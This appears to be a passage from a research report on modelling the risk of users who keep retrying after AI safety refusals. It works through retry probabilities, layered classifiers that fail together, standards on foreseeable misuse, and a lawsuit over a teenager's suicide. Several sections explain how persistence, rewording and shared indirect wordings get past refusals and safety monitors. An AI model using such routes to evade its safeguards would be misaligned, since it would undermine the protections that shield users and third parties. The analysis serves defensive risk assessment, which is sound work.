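Other studies have asked people what they think of refusals. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 participants rate prepared responses to requests that could be innocent or harmful depending on the purpose. Each participant saw eight requests and was told to imagine either a benign or a malicious reason for making each one. The responses ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer, with "partial compliance" in between. Partial compliance gives general information without usable detail and never openly refuses.

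Participants preferred full answers whichever motive they had been given. Partial compliance was the most popular alternative, with less than half the negative reactions that flat refusals drew. It could either reduce or increase persistence. Some users might not notice that the model had withheld anything, so they would have no reason to try again. Others might take the reply for a poor answer and ask for more detail. In a log, their next message would look like an ordinary follow-up question, and a study that searched for retries after refusals would miss it.

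In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied capability refusals with 599 participants. Each participant judged 18 responses from a system that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they recognized that the false answers were less accurate. When the system explained that it had too little information or conflicting information, participants were more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. Those who strongly disliked uncertainty judged systems that refused more harshly.

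The finding about frequent refusals may not apply to people who persist, even though they also see one refusal after another. The participants saw refusals of different questions, and none of the refusals cited a safety policy.

Neither experiment measured whether participants would have tried again. They rated responses the researchers had prepared, and in the 2025 study they also said how willing they would be to use the system in future. Dissatisfaction is not evidence of a retry, because a person can be annoyed by a refusal and leave, or accept it calmly and still try a different wording. In the ChatGPT study by Kim and colleagues, refusals had the second-highest average dissatisfaction score of the seven categories, yet users often did nothing further after them. Estimating r from such ratings could give too high a figure, because the most annoyed users may be the ones who quit.

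### What logs leave out

Even a complete log of one service would lack some of the data a risk estimate needs, because it would omit attempts made on other services and might not link one person's attempts from two accounts. Suppose 100 people receive a safety refusal. Twenty try again in the same conversation, 15 open a new one with the same account and 15 go to another service. A study of single conversations would find that 20% continued, and a study that linked conversations by account would find 35%, but the true figure would be 50%.

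Logs also don't record why a conversation ended. Someone who leaves after a refusal may have given up, accepted the explanation, or found the answer with a search engine, and someone who leaves after a partial answer may have what they wanted. O'Brien and colleagues had the same problem with capability refusals, and usually couldn't tell from the transcript what the user had come to believe.

Users' intent is even harder to determine, because a student, a novelist and a would-be attacker can all type the same words and give the same reasons. This is a bigger problem for estimating how often withheld content reaches someone who would use it to cause harm than for estimating how often it gets out at all.

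A log could show how often retries succeed, but that rate may not apply to all refused requests. Suppose that half of refused requests are borderline, with a 40% chance of success on a second attempt, and the other half are clearly forbidden, with a 2% chance. If people retry 60% of the borderline requests and 10% of the forbidden ones, about 35% of the recorded retries succeed, while the average chance over all refused requests is 21%. An analyst who applied the 35% to clearly forbidden requests would greatly overestimate their 2% chance of success on a single retry.

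### Missing numbers

None of these studies reports how many people try again after a safety refusal. A risk model needs that figure for each successive refusal, because the people who remain after several refusals are not typical of those who started. Suppose half of users always stop at the first refusal, and the others have a 90% chance of continuing after each one. Overall, 45% of users continue after the first refusal. If all earlier attempts failed, about 19% would reach a tenth attempt, but an analyst who assumed that everyone had a constant retry probability r of 45% would expect fewer than one in a thousand to do so.

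The model also needs to specify what kind of attempt comes next. A repeated prompt, a reworded request, an argument in the same conversation and a fresh start have different chances of success, partly because a visible refusal can change the AI's next response. These chances should be estimated from attempts that real people wrote, judged against the original request.

Researchers should break down all these numbers by subject, because an average over all refusals would mostly reflect the common, less dangerous requests. People may readily rephrase a refused question about medication or song lyrics but hardly ever persist with one about weapons, or the few who ask about weapons may be unusually determined.

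Providers could calculate much of this from their own records, because they can link conversations to accounts and see which safeguard stopped each attempt. They couldn't see attempts on other services or reliably tell why someone stopped. Researchers could help fill both gaps by applying Kim and colleagues' approach to safety refusals. Volunteers would submit their histories from every service they use and explain what they did after each refusal, although people with something to hide would be unlikely to volunteer.

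## Should a persistent but unskilled user be modeled as independent or as quasi-adversarial?

An analyst without good data on retries after safety refusals must still decide how to model the users who retry. The simplest model counts each user as one random event. A more realistic one lets the user try repeatedly until they succeed or give up, and may also let the single-attempt success probability p rise as the user gains practice. The most pessimistic model assumes that every user does as well as the best attacker would. If p starts at 1%, the estimate of one user's chance of success can range from 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the model.

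### One event per user

If we model each user as one random event with success probability p, a thousand users with p = 1% produce ten successes on average. This model is accurate only if each user makes a single attempt or further attempts don't raise the chance of success.

Modeling each user as making a single independent attempt is sometimes accurate enough. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and only one user in ten tries again after each failure, a user's true chance of success is 1.1% instead of 1%. If the outcome is fixed for each pair of user and request, the model is exactly right no matter how often the user retries. An analyst who only wants to know how much withheld content gets out can also count attempts instead of users. The expected number of successful attempts is the number of attempts times their average probability of success, even if the attempts depend on one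 another.

The model goes wrong when an analyst takes p from a test with one attempt per request and multiplies it by the number of users, because that leaves out every retry.

### Draws until success or giving up

Suppose that after each failed attempt the user tries again with the continuation probability r, and otherwise gives up for good. Let P be the chance that the user eventually succeeds. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, which has probability 1 − p, the user continues with probability r and is then back at the start, with the same chance P as before. So

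P = p + (1 − p) r P,

and solving for P gives

P = p / (1 − r(1 − p)).

The average number of attempts is 1/(1 − r(1 − p)), so P is p times the average number of attempts. When p is small compared with 1 − r, P is close to p/(1 − r). In that case, persistence multiplies p by about 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99.

We can also calculate P from the two ways an attempt can be the user's last. The user either succeeds, with probability p, or fails and then quits, with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). The odds of eventual success are the first probability divided by the second. At p = 1% and r = 0.99 the two are nearly equal, so the user has about an even chance of eventually succeeding.

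The table shows P for three values of r. In the last column, used in the discussion of learning below, p starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure.

| Continuation probability r | Average attempts if p stays at 1% | P if p stays at 1% | P if p rises with each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9% | 37% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 50% | 90% |

This model is arguably the best default for ordinary users. It requires only two quantities, both of which a provider could estimate from its records, and no assumption about the user's skill or motive. It describes resampling in fresh conversations well, and also rewording if the new wordings are on average no better than the old ones.

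Both p and r vary between users, and using averages in the formula causes errors in opposite directions. Averaging p overstates success, as it does for ASR@N. If half of all requests have a p of 2% and the other half never succeed, the average p is 1%, and at r = 0.99 the formula gives a success rate of 50% when the true rate is 34%. Averaging r understates success, for example when a few users are very persistent.

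### A thousand users, ten of them very persistent

Suppose 1,000 users each make a request with p = 1%, where r is 0.5 for 990 of them and 0.99 for the other ten. The larger group has about 20 expected successes (990 × 1.98%), and the ten persistent users have about 5 (10 × 50%). Persistent users are therefore 1% of the population but account for about a fifth of the expected successes.

The average r of the whole population is 0.505. Using that average in the formula gives 20 expected successes instead of 25, so the contribution of the ten persistent users almost disappears. Counting each user as one event would give 10 expected successes.

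Persistent users account for a larger share of successes as the safeguard improves. If p falls from 1% to 0.1%, expected successes fall from about 20 to 2.0 in the larger group, but only from 5 to 0.9 among the ten persistent users, whose share of the total rises from a fifth to nearly a third. At p = 1%, half of the persistent users succeed and stop early. With a better safeguard they keep trying for longer, which offsets part of the improvement.

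None of these figures measures harm, because P is only the probability that someone gets the withheld content. ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of safety standards, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. To estimate expected harm from P, an analyst also needs the chance that a successful user acts on the content and the damage that would follow.

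Suppose one in 1,000 casual users and one in ten persistent users would use the content to hurt someone. The casual group produces about 0.02 expected harmful successes and the persistent group about 0.5, so the ten persistent users account for 96% of the total. If the two groups were equally likely to act, those ten would account for a fifth of it. We can't determine from persistence alone which assumption is closer to the truth.

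Multiplying overall averages can understate the danger. In the example, about 0.2% of all users would act on the content, and 0.2% of 25 successes is 0.05 harmful successes, a tenth of the correct figure of 0.52. The product is too low because the people most likely to succeed are also the most likely to act. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) raises this objection to a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security used for terrorism. It lists the failure to adjust for correlations among the three factors as one of several basic faults.

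An analyst should estimate severity, like frequency and intent, separately for each subject and group of users, because twenty successes at getting song lyrics matter less than one at getting usable instructions for a weapon. The analyst should then multiply the three estimates within each subject and group before adding up the results.

### Users who learn

A user may improve with practice. If p starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, as in the last column of the table, a user with r = 0.9 has a 37% chance of success, compared with 9% if p stays at 1%. With r = 0.5, the chance rises only from 2% to 4%, because most people leave before they learn much. An analyst who finds that r is low for a subject can therefore mostly ignore learning.

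Zheng, Morgan and colleagues found that clarifying a purpose brings more help. A person could discover this by accident and then do it deliberately. The lesson may also carry over to the next request, so that someone who struggled with the first starts the second with a higher p.

On the other hand, an unskilled person learns little from a bare refusal, and participants in Kim and colleagues' study who knew less about language models were more likely to repeat themselves. Users may also try their best idea first, in which case p falls as they run out of ideas.

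What one user learns can spread to others, so users are not fully independent of one another. Smartcard security evaluators already allow for a similar effect. JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* separates the effort of identifying an attack from the effort of exploiting it, for example after somebody has published a script on the internet. Reusing an attack may not require the expertise needed to find it. On an AI service, an unskilled user's p can therefore jump because of something a stranger discovered.

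Shared discoveries change both the average number of successes and how they are distributed over time. In the population of 1,000, independent users would produce about 25 successes, and between 15 and 35 in most repetitions. If users copy one another, many periods may have fewer successes than that and a few may have hundreds. A developer who checked only the average over several quiet months would miss the risk of those large bursts.

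### The worst case

The most cautious model treats every user as an adversary who makes the best available attempt. The analyst then needs only an estimate of what the strongest attacker can do, not r or the distribution of p across users. There is a good argument for this model when content could contribute to mass casualties, because one success may be unacceptable whoever achieves it, and unskilled people can use the method if it becomes public.

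However, the worst case describes ordinary users very poorly. If an analyst assumed that every curious student succeeded as often as FAR.AI's testers did on the two models they broke, practically everyone would be expected to get past the safeguards. The worst-case estimate also doesn't reflect many real improvements. Cutting p from 1% to 0.1% reduces expected successes in the population of 1,000 from 25 to 3, but the worst-case estimate stays the same if an expert can still get past the safeguards.

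### Fixed probabilities and adaptive opponents

Risk analysts had a similar argument about terrorism. Probabilistic risk assessment, originally developed for engineered systems such as nuclear reactors, assigns probabilities to events and combines them. Ezell and colleagues defended its use for terrorism in 2010, arguing that conditioning a probability on current knowledge is fundamentally the same for an attack as for an earthquake. Brown and Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that an attacker can study the options, and even the defender's assessment, before choosing what to do.

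In one of their examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Both sides initially believe that attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. A conventional assessment predicts attack B and recommends using all the defensive resources against it.

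But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether attack B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the attacker will switch to attack A. Defending only against attack B saves 540,000 lives on average (60% × 900,000). Defending partly against both saves 576,000, because it also helps when the attacker switches and attack A succeeds. The defender's original estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but treating attack B as certain led to the wrong decision.

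Patience is another example. If conditions vary from day to day, a patient attacker can wait until the chance of success is high enough, and so succeeds more often than an impatient one against the same defenses. The probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs, therefore has no definite value until the analyst specifies when the attacker will act. Similarly, with retries, the analyst has to specify when the user will stop. A figure for P that leaves out r is incomplete, and it may be out of date once the provider starts banning accounts, since bans change r.

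Cox's earlier paper recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defense and then chooses a defense with those responses in mind. Brown and Cox favor robust optimization, in which the defender lists the attack probabilities consistent with what is known and chooses the defense with the smallest worst-case expected loss across that list.

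*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) answers objections that Ezell raised in a letter to the journal. Ezell pointed out that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know when they estimate attack probabilities, and Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot condition on knowledge they don't have. He also complained that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work at the scale of real terrorism risk. They replied that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, which is true but doesn't address whether their own methods would scale.

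Ezell also cited a US forecasting program with standards of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that program, which found that crude models could come close to those standards while missing every new outbreak of conflict. Similarly, a risk model for AI safeguards could predict next month's total of harmful responses well by repeating last month's, and still give no warning of a newly shared method of bypassing the safeguards.

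Ezell's point about analysts has some merit, however. Brown and Cox themselves calculate a 40% probability that the attacker will choose attack A, once they have specified what the attacker can find out. They also say that an analyst can model an attacker's future information with decision trees or game trees. Their argument is therefore much weaker against probabilities derived from a model of the opponent's decision than against probabilities that ignore how the opponent decides.

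Frequencies are more useful for modeling ordinary chatbot users than terrorists, because a large service has far more refusals to learn from than a government has terrorist attacks, and few people who reword a refused question have read the provider's risk assessment. Some of the argument still applies. A user loses very little when refused, so a person can try several services and continue with whichever one answers most readily. The average p across services would then understate that person's chance of success.

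Robust optimization also suggests a way to handle uncertainty about whether users learn. With r = 0.9, a user's chance of success is 9% if p stays at 1% and 37% if p rises as in the table. If an added safeguard would be worthwhile at either figure, the provider can adopt it without settling whether users learn. Brown and Cox make the general point that information has no value if it can't change a decision. If the safeguard is worthwhile only at 37%, the provider has a good reason to measure learning.

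### What data could tell the models apart

The obvious statistic is the success rate by attempt number. An analyst calculates the share of first attempts that succeed, then the share of second attempts, and so on. If hardly anyone makes a second attempt, one event per user is a good model. If every user has the same constant probability p of success on each attempt, the success rate is level. If users learn, it should rise.

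Differences in difficulty between requests lower the success rate on later attempts, because the easy requests succeed first and drop out. This fall can be large enough to hide real learning. The table shows 100 users with an easy request and 100 with a hard one, all of whom continue until they succeed. Every user's chance of success improves with each attempt.

| Attempt | Chance on an easy request | Chance on a hard request | Users still trying (easy, hard) | Observed success rate |
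|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% | 100, 100 | 21% |
| 2 | 45% | 3% | 60, 98 | 19% |
| 3 | 50% | 4% | 33, 95 | 16% |
| 4 | 55% | 5% | 17, 91 | 13% |

The chance of success on a hard request has more than doubled with practice, but an analyst who saw only the last column might conclude that users get worse.

A rising rate doesn't prove learning either, because people choose when to quit. Suppose half of requests have a constant p of 10% and the other half a constant p of 1%. If 90% of users continue after failing on the easier requests, but only 30% continue after failing on the harder ones, the observed rate rises from 5.5% on the first attempt to 7.6% on the second. The rate rises without any learning because users with harder requests are more likely to quit.

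Pooling data from different kinds of people can reverse a comparison. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of two types of attack, carried out by elite or ordinary attackers.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

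Attack B is more effective for both groups, but attack A looks about four times as effective in the pooled data because elite attackers nearly always chose it. A provider could make the same mistake when comparing ways of retrying. If experienced users prefer to start new conversations and novices prefer to argue, starting a new conversation may seem more effective than it would be for any given person.

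To separate learning from heterogeneity, an analyst needs to compare the same user's earlier and later attempts. A provider could take users who made at least five attempts at a request and replay each user's first and fifth attempts many times, with their conversation histories, on one fixed version of the model. The provider would have to judge both attempts against the original request. Because the person and the aim are the same, differences between people or requests can't explain a higher success rate on the fifth attempt. Fixing the model version also rules out changes in the safeguards over time.

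This comparison still leaves out people who quit or succeeded before the fifth attempt, so it measures learning only among people who kept trying. The provider could also test whether learning carries over between requests by comparing the same person's first attempts at earlier and later requests of similar difficulty. It would need a way to grade difficulty that doesn't depend on who succeeded.

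Researchers also need to test the worst-case model, which they could do by giving skilled testers and ordinary people the same requests and the same number of attempts. Treating ordinary people as adversaries would be reasonable if they nearly matched the skilled testers' success rate after ten attempts, but it would greatly exaggerate the risk they pose if their success rate stayed close to that of random rewording.

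Until such comparisons exist, the best starting point for ordinary users is probably a model of repeated draws, with separate values of p and r for different subjects and groups. An analyst can then add a rising p to see whether it would change any decision. For the few subjects where a single success could be catastrophic, the assessment should also include a worst-case estimate, though this does not describe the typical user.

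### How standards classify such a user

Engineers have long had to decide how much misuse to plan for. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier didn't intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The behavior of all types of users counts, including children and older people. The guide's procedure for reducing risk begins with identifying the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse. ISO/IEC add that designers should consider known, predictable behavior even when suppliers think customers are using a product wrongly.

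Retrying a request after a refusal, or explaining it differently, is surely predictable. The definition also doesn't require the misuse to be accidental. The glossary entry *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), gives a closely related definition and notes that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. Deliberate rewording can therefore still be foreseeable misuse.

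Medical device standards distinguish normal use from "abnormal use", which includes sabotage, gross negligence and intentional disregard of safety information, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers. Someone who carries on after reading a refusal doesn't clearly fit the last of these, because a refusal often doesn't explain a hazard and the user may honestly think that the system misunderstood. The category fits better when a person knows about the danger and deliberately works around the protection.

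The EU's AI Act also uses Guide 51's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 defines it as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of such misuse along with those of intended use. A general chatbot doesn't count as high-risk merely because people could misuse it, so Article 9 doesn't automatically cover the retries discussed here.

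Security standards start from the attacker rather than the product's intended use. IEC 62443, a series from the international body for electrical standards (IEC), covers the protection of industrial control systems, such as those in factories and power plants. According to the IEC, Part 3-3 defines four security levels. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* describes level 1 as protection against casual or coincidental violations. Level 2 covers intentional violations by people with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation. The two higher levels assume more sophisticated attackers.

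A persistent but unskilled user falls between security levels 1 and 2 of IEC 62443. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* associates level 1 with people who have no attack skills and cause violations by mistake. Somebody who rewords a refused request also has no attack skills but acts on purpose, using means as simple as any at level 2. ISASecure's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) argues that buyers and suppliers should treat level 2 as the minimum because level 1 doesn't address intentional attacks. By the same reasoning, a safeguard tested only against accidental requests for harmful content would be inadequate for users who knowingly try again.

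Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, rates the difficulty of an attack by its "attack potential". Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, lists the five factors in this rating: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. Evaluators give points for each factor, and a higher total means an attack demands more from the attacker.

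GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, gives the ranges for four of them. Expertise runs from 0 for a layperson to 8 for multiple experts, knowledge of the product from 0 for public knowledge to 11 for critical knowledge, and opportunity from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for the most difficult access. Time runs from 1 for an attack that takes less than a week to 19 for one that takes more than six months. A layperson who needs a few days of retries on a public chatbot would therefore score 1 out of a possible 48, before equipment is counted.

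A low score counts against the product because it means almost anyone could carry out the attack. On this scale, someone who gets through by retrying is an attacker, though the weakest kind, and their lack of skill makes the failure more serious. The framework wasn't designed for AI refusals, which succeed or fail partly by chance, so an evaluator would have to decide how likely an attack must be to succeed before it counts. Its treatment of opportunity is still useful, though. If a service allows unlimited attempts, needing many of them counts in the defense's favor only to the extent that they take time.

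These schemes use different terms for the user, but under all of them a designer should consider the behavior. Product safety standards include it because it is predictable, and security standards include it because it requires little of the user. Neither group provides a value for p or r, or a reason to assume that p rises.

### The dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI*

A California lawsuit raises the question of how to classify a persistent user who was also the person harmed. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Both the original *Complaint* and the *First Amended Complaint* claim strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn.

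OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Its response, quoted in Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. The company points to terms of service that forbid users to seek advice on self-harm from ChatGPT. Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argues he repeatedly bypassed the safety mechanisms. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months, according to Silberling's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* (2025).

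The family claims that the death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, rejects the charge that Adam broke the rules and says Adam used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

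OpenAI and the family can both use the same history to support their case. OpenAI can argue that more than 100 directions to seek help suggest that the safeguards often worked and that the user continued despite clear warnings. It can add that a provider cannot reliably check the purpose a user gives. The family can argue that a long series of warnings and flags suggests that the company could see the behavior continuing, which makes "unforeseeable" hard to defend. They can also argue that giving another reason for a request is a normal part of conversation, and that a safeguard that fails when someone does this is defective.

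Guide 51's reasoning favors the family on foreseeability, though it is not the legal test in a California court. It ranks safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last, and says that such information can't substitute for the other two. By that standard, a clause in the terms of service can't replace a safeguard. The guide also asks designers to consider vulnerable consumers, including people at greater risk because of their age or mental condition. It doesn't address whether the product caused the death, which OpenAI disputes, or how a court should weigh deliberate evasion if the evidence shows it.

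Outsiders can't settle that from the published figures. OpenAI submitted the chat logs under seal and says the complaint uses selected passages that need more context. Some mentions of suicide may not have been requests for withheld content, and some directions to seek help may not have been refusals. The counts therefore don't give a value for p or r, or show whether rewording changed the outcome.

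Later proceedings have not resolved the issue. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let a suit over another death continue. The ruling concerned whether the case could run alongside a related one in state court, and didn't decide whether a user's conduct was misuse. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argues it couldn't have known what the user planned. That argument concerns one person's actions, and a provider that can't predict those may still know that, among millions of users, some will keep asking after a refusal.

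Whether a user circumvented a safeguard or used the system in a foreseeable way may determine who a court holds responsible. In a risk estimate, the user's purpose matters only if it changes the chance or severity of harm, and users can come to serious harm without any hostile intent.

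## What do repeated attempts do to several safeguards used together?

For a service with several safeguards, p is the chance that one attempt gets past all of them. Developers often test each safeguard separately, so an analyst has to combine the results to get p. Multiplying the miss rates works only if the safeguards fail independently, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. To calculate the chance of success over many attempts from p, the analyst must also make an assumption about whether the outcome of one attempt predicts the outcome of the next.

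Assuming that layers fail independently understates p if they tend to fail together, while assuming that attempts are independent overstates what retrying achieves if a failed attempt predicts more failures.

### Two layers and a hundred attempts

If two layers each miss 1% of attempts, and an attempt succeeds only if both miss it, the estimated chance of at least one success in 100 attempts depends almost entirely on how strongly the analyst assumes the misses are related.

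| Layers | Attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 1% |
| Always fail together | Independent | 63% |
| Always fail together | Same outcome every time | 1% |
| No assumption | No assumption | at most 100% |

Suppose two layers of safeguards each fail on 1% of attempts, and someone makes 100 attempts. If the layers fail independently, the chance p that a single attempt gets past both is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. If they always fail together, p is 1%. When the attempts are independent of each other, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^100, which is about 1% in the first case and 63% in the second. If the layers always fail together and every attempt has the same outcome as the first, the chance remains 1%.

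Even without any assumption, p can't exceed 1%, because both layers have to miss. A hundred attempts can multiply that chance by at most 100, which gives the limit of 100%. A user could reach this limit if exactly one of 100 wordings gets past both layers and the user tries them all in random order. Each attempt on its own has a 1% chance of succeeding, but one of them is certain to succeed.

The two 1% results agree only by coincidence. With 1,000 attempts, the chance rises to 9.5% if everything is independent and stays at 1% if every attempt has the same outcome. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence in both steps can therefore get the right answer for one number of attempts and a wrong one for another.

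Real services can combine these cases. If one layer is a classifier that reads only the prompt, resampling normally gives only the other layer new chances to fail. If each layer fails 1% of the time and the two are otherwise independent, 100 resampled attempts succeed with probability 1% × 63%, or 0.63%, and no number of attempts can raise this above 1%. A person who rewords the request gives both layers a new input. If all outcomes are independent, their chance of success reaches 63% after 10,000 attempts.

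### Limits on joint failure

Let a and b be the miss rates of two layers on the same set of attempts. Whatever the dependence between them, the Fréchet bounds limit how often both miss:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(a, b).

The upper bound holds because the two layers can't both miss an attempt more often than the better layer misses one. For the lower bound, the chance that at least one layer stops the attempt is at most (1 − a) + (1 − b), so the chance that neither does is at least a + b − 1. The lower bound matters only for poor safeguards. If two layers miss 80% and 70% of attempts, at least 50% of attempts must get past both. If each layer misses 1%, the share that gets past both could be anywhere from 0 to 1%.

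Developers can aim for the low end of the range by designing layers to cover each other's gaps. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system that uses one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The prompt classifier can block attempts to get around the response classifier.

An analyst who knows the correlation ρ between the two layers' misses can replace the bounds with an exact value. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula as

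P(both miss) = ab + ρ √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b)).

When misses are rare, even a tiny correlation between two layers' misses greatly increases how often both miss the same attempt. If each layer misses 1% of attempts, a correlation of 0.01 doubles the joint miss rate, from 0.01% to about 0.02%. A correlation of 0.4 raises it to about 0.41%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts rises from 1% with uncorrelated layers to 33%. Layers that rarely fail may therefore miss together much more often than independent layers would, even if their measured correlation is "near zero".

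Both the bounds and the formula assume that the layers evaluate the same input. A layer that edits the prompt or changes how the model generates its response can change what later layers receive, so its effect on the whole system may differ from its effect when tested alone.

### Why separately built layers fail together

Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they hoped to make systems more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program. According to the survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), this approach depends on the versions failing independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that the versions generally won't, even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods.

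Applied to safeguards, let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that each layer misses attempt x. Suppose the layers are independent once x is fixed, so that both miss it with probability a(x)b(x). Averaging over all attempts gives

P(both miss) = E[a(x)] E[b(x)] + Cov(a(x), b(x)),

where E is the average and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the attempts that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. In Eckhardt and Lee's case, a single development process produces both versions, so a(x) and b(x) are the same function. The covariance is then that function's variance, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Multiplying the average miss rates therefore understates joint failure whenever difficulty varies. With different methods, as in Littlewood and Miller's model, the covariance can be negative. If one layer misses 2% of attempts on half of the subjects and none on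 the rest, and the other layer does the reverse, each misses 1% overall but they never miss together.

Suppose one request in ten is hard for both of two layers. Each layer misses 10% of attempts at the hard requests and none at the others. Each layer's average miss rate is 1%, but together they miss 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, of attempts, ten times what independence predicts. Over 100 attempts, a hard request has a 63% chance of at least one success, so the average over all requests is 6.3%. Assuming independence throughout would give 1%, while using the correct joint rate of 0.1% but ignoring the differences between requests would give 9.5%.

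*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated a classic test of this theory with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote for the same task. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The programs weren't safeguards, but the result shows that building components separately still doesn't guarantee that they fail independently.

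### What the first success selects

A person who keeps rewording a request and stops at the first success ends up with an unusual wording. If q(x) is the chance of trying wording x on any attempt, the chance that x is the wording that finally succeeds is proportional to

q(x) a(x) b(x).

The product a(x)b(x) is highest for wordings that both layers tend to miss. A user who stops at the first success therefore selects for these wordings without looking for them, and may not know that there are two layers.

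For example, suppose one wording in 1,000 exploits a weakness that both layers share, and each layer misses such wordings half the time. Each layer misses the other wordings 0.95% of the time, so its average miss rate is about 1%. With only one layer, the wordings that exploit the weakness would account for about 5% of successful attempts. With both layers, they account for 73%, because the second layer stops nearly all the other wordings that get past the first but only half of these.

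The correlation between the layers in this example is only about 0.02, but it more than triples the joint miss rate, from 0.01% to 0.034%, and raises the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from 1% to 3.3%. A wording that has worked once works again about 18% of the time. If a user posts that wording online, other people who try it could therefore be more than 500 times as likely to succeed as with a random attempt.

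An adversary who deliberately looks for shared weaknesses changes q(x). If they learned to use only the confusing wordings, they would succeed on 25% of attempts and have a 94% chance of at least one success in ten, compared with 0.34% for ten undirected attempts. The provider can use the joint miss rate to estimate how often undirected retrying will find the shared weakness, but that estimate may not hold for directed search.

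When a provider later reviews its records, the successful attempts it uncovers can help it find weaknesses that the layers share. But these attempts are a poor sample for estimating how often either layer misses attempts in general, because they include only those that both layers missed.

### Refusals and classifiers on the same requests

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured joint failure without an attacker. The study used 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions that stated the same aim more or less directly. Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma 4 31B, an open model from 2026, and counted a request as answered if at least one response complied. The model answered 12 requests in the bluntest version, 71 in the plain one and 340 in the most indirect.

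Four classifiers, two of them from 2024, judged the same prompts, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The table covers the plain version of the prompts, and the model answered 11.0% of these. The joint figures are calculated from the rates Karne reports.

| Classifier | Requests the classifier missed | Both layers failed, if independent | Both layers failed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
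| Llama Guard 3 | 23% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 11% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 26% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

Both layers failed together two to three times as often as they would if their failures were independent, but the joint failure rates were well below the upper bound of about 11%. These rates are for eight resampled attempts, because the model had eight chances to comply and each classifier judged the prompt once.

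Wording had a large effect on both layers. The model refused 344 requests in their bluntest version but answered them in a less direct one, and each classifier let through between 153 and 321 of these. When two automated graders judged the answers against the original request, both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344, which suggests that the model was usually not just answering a milder request.

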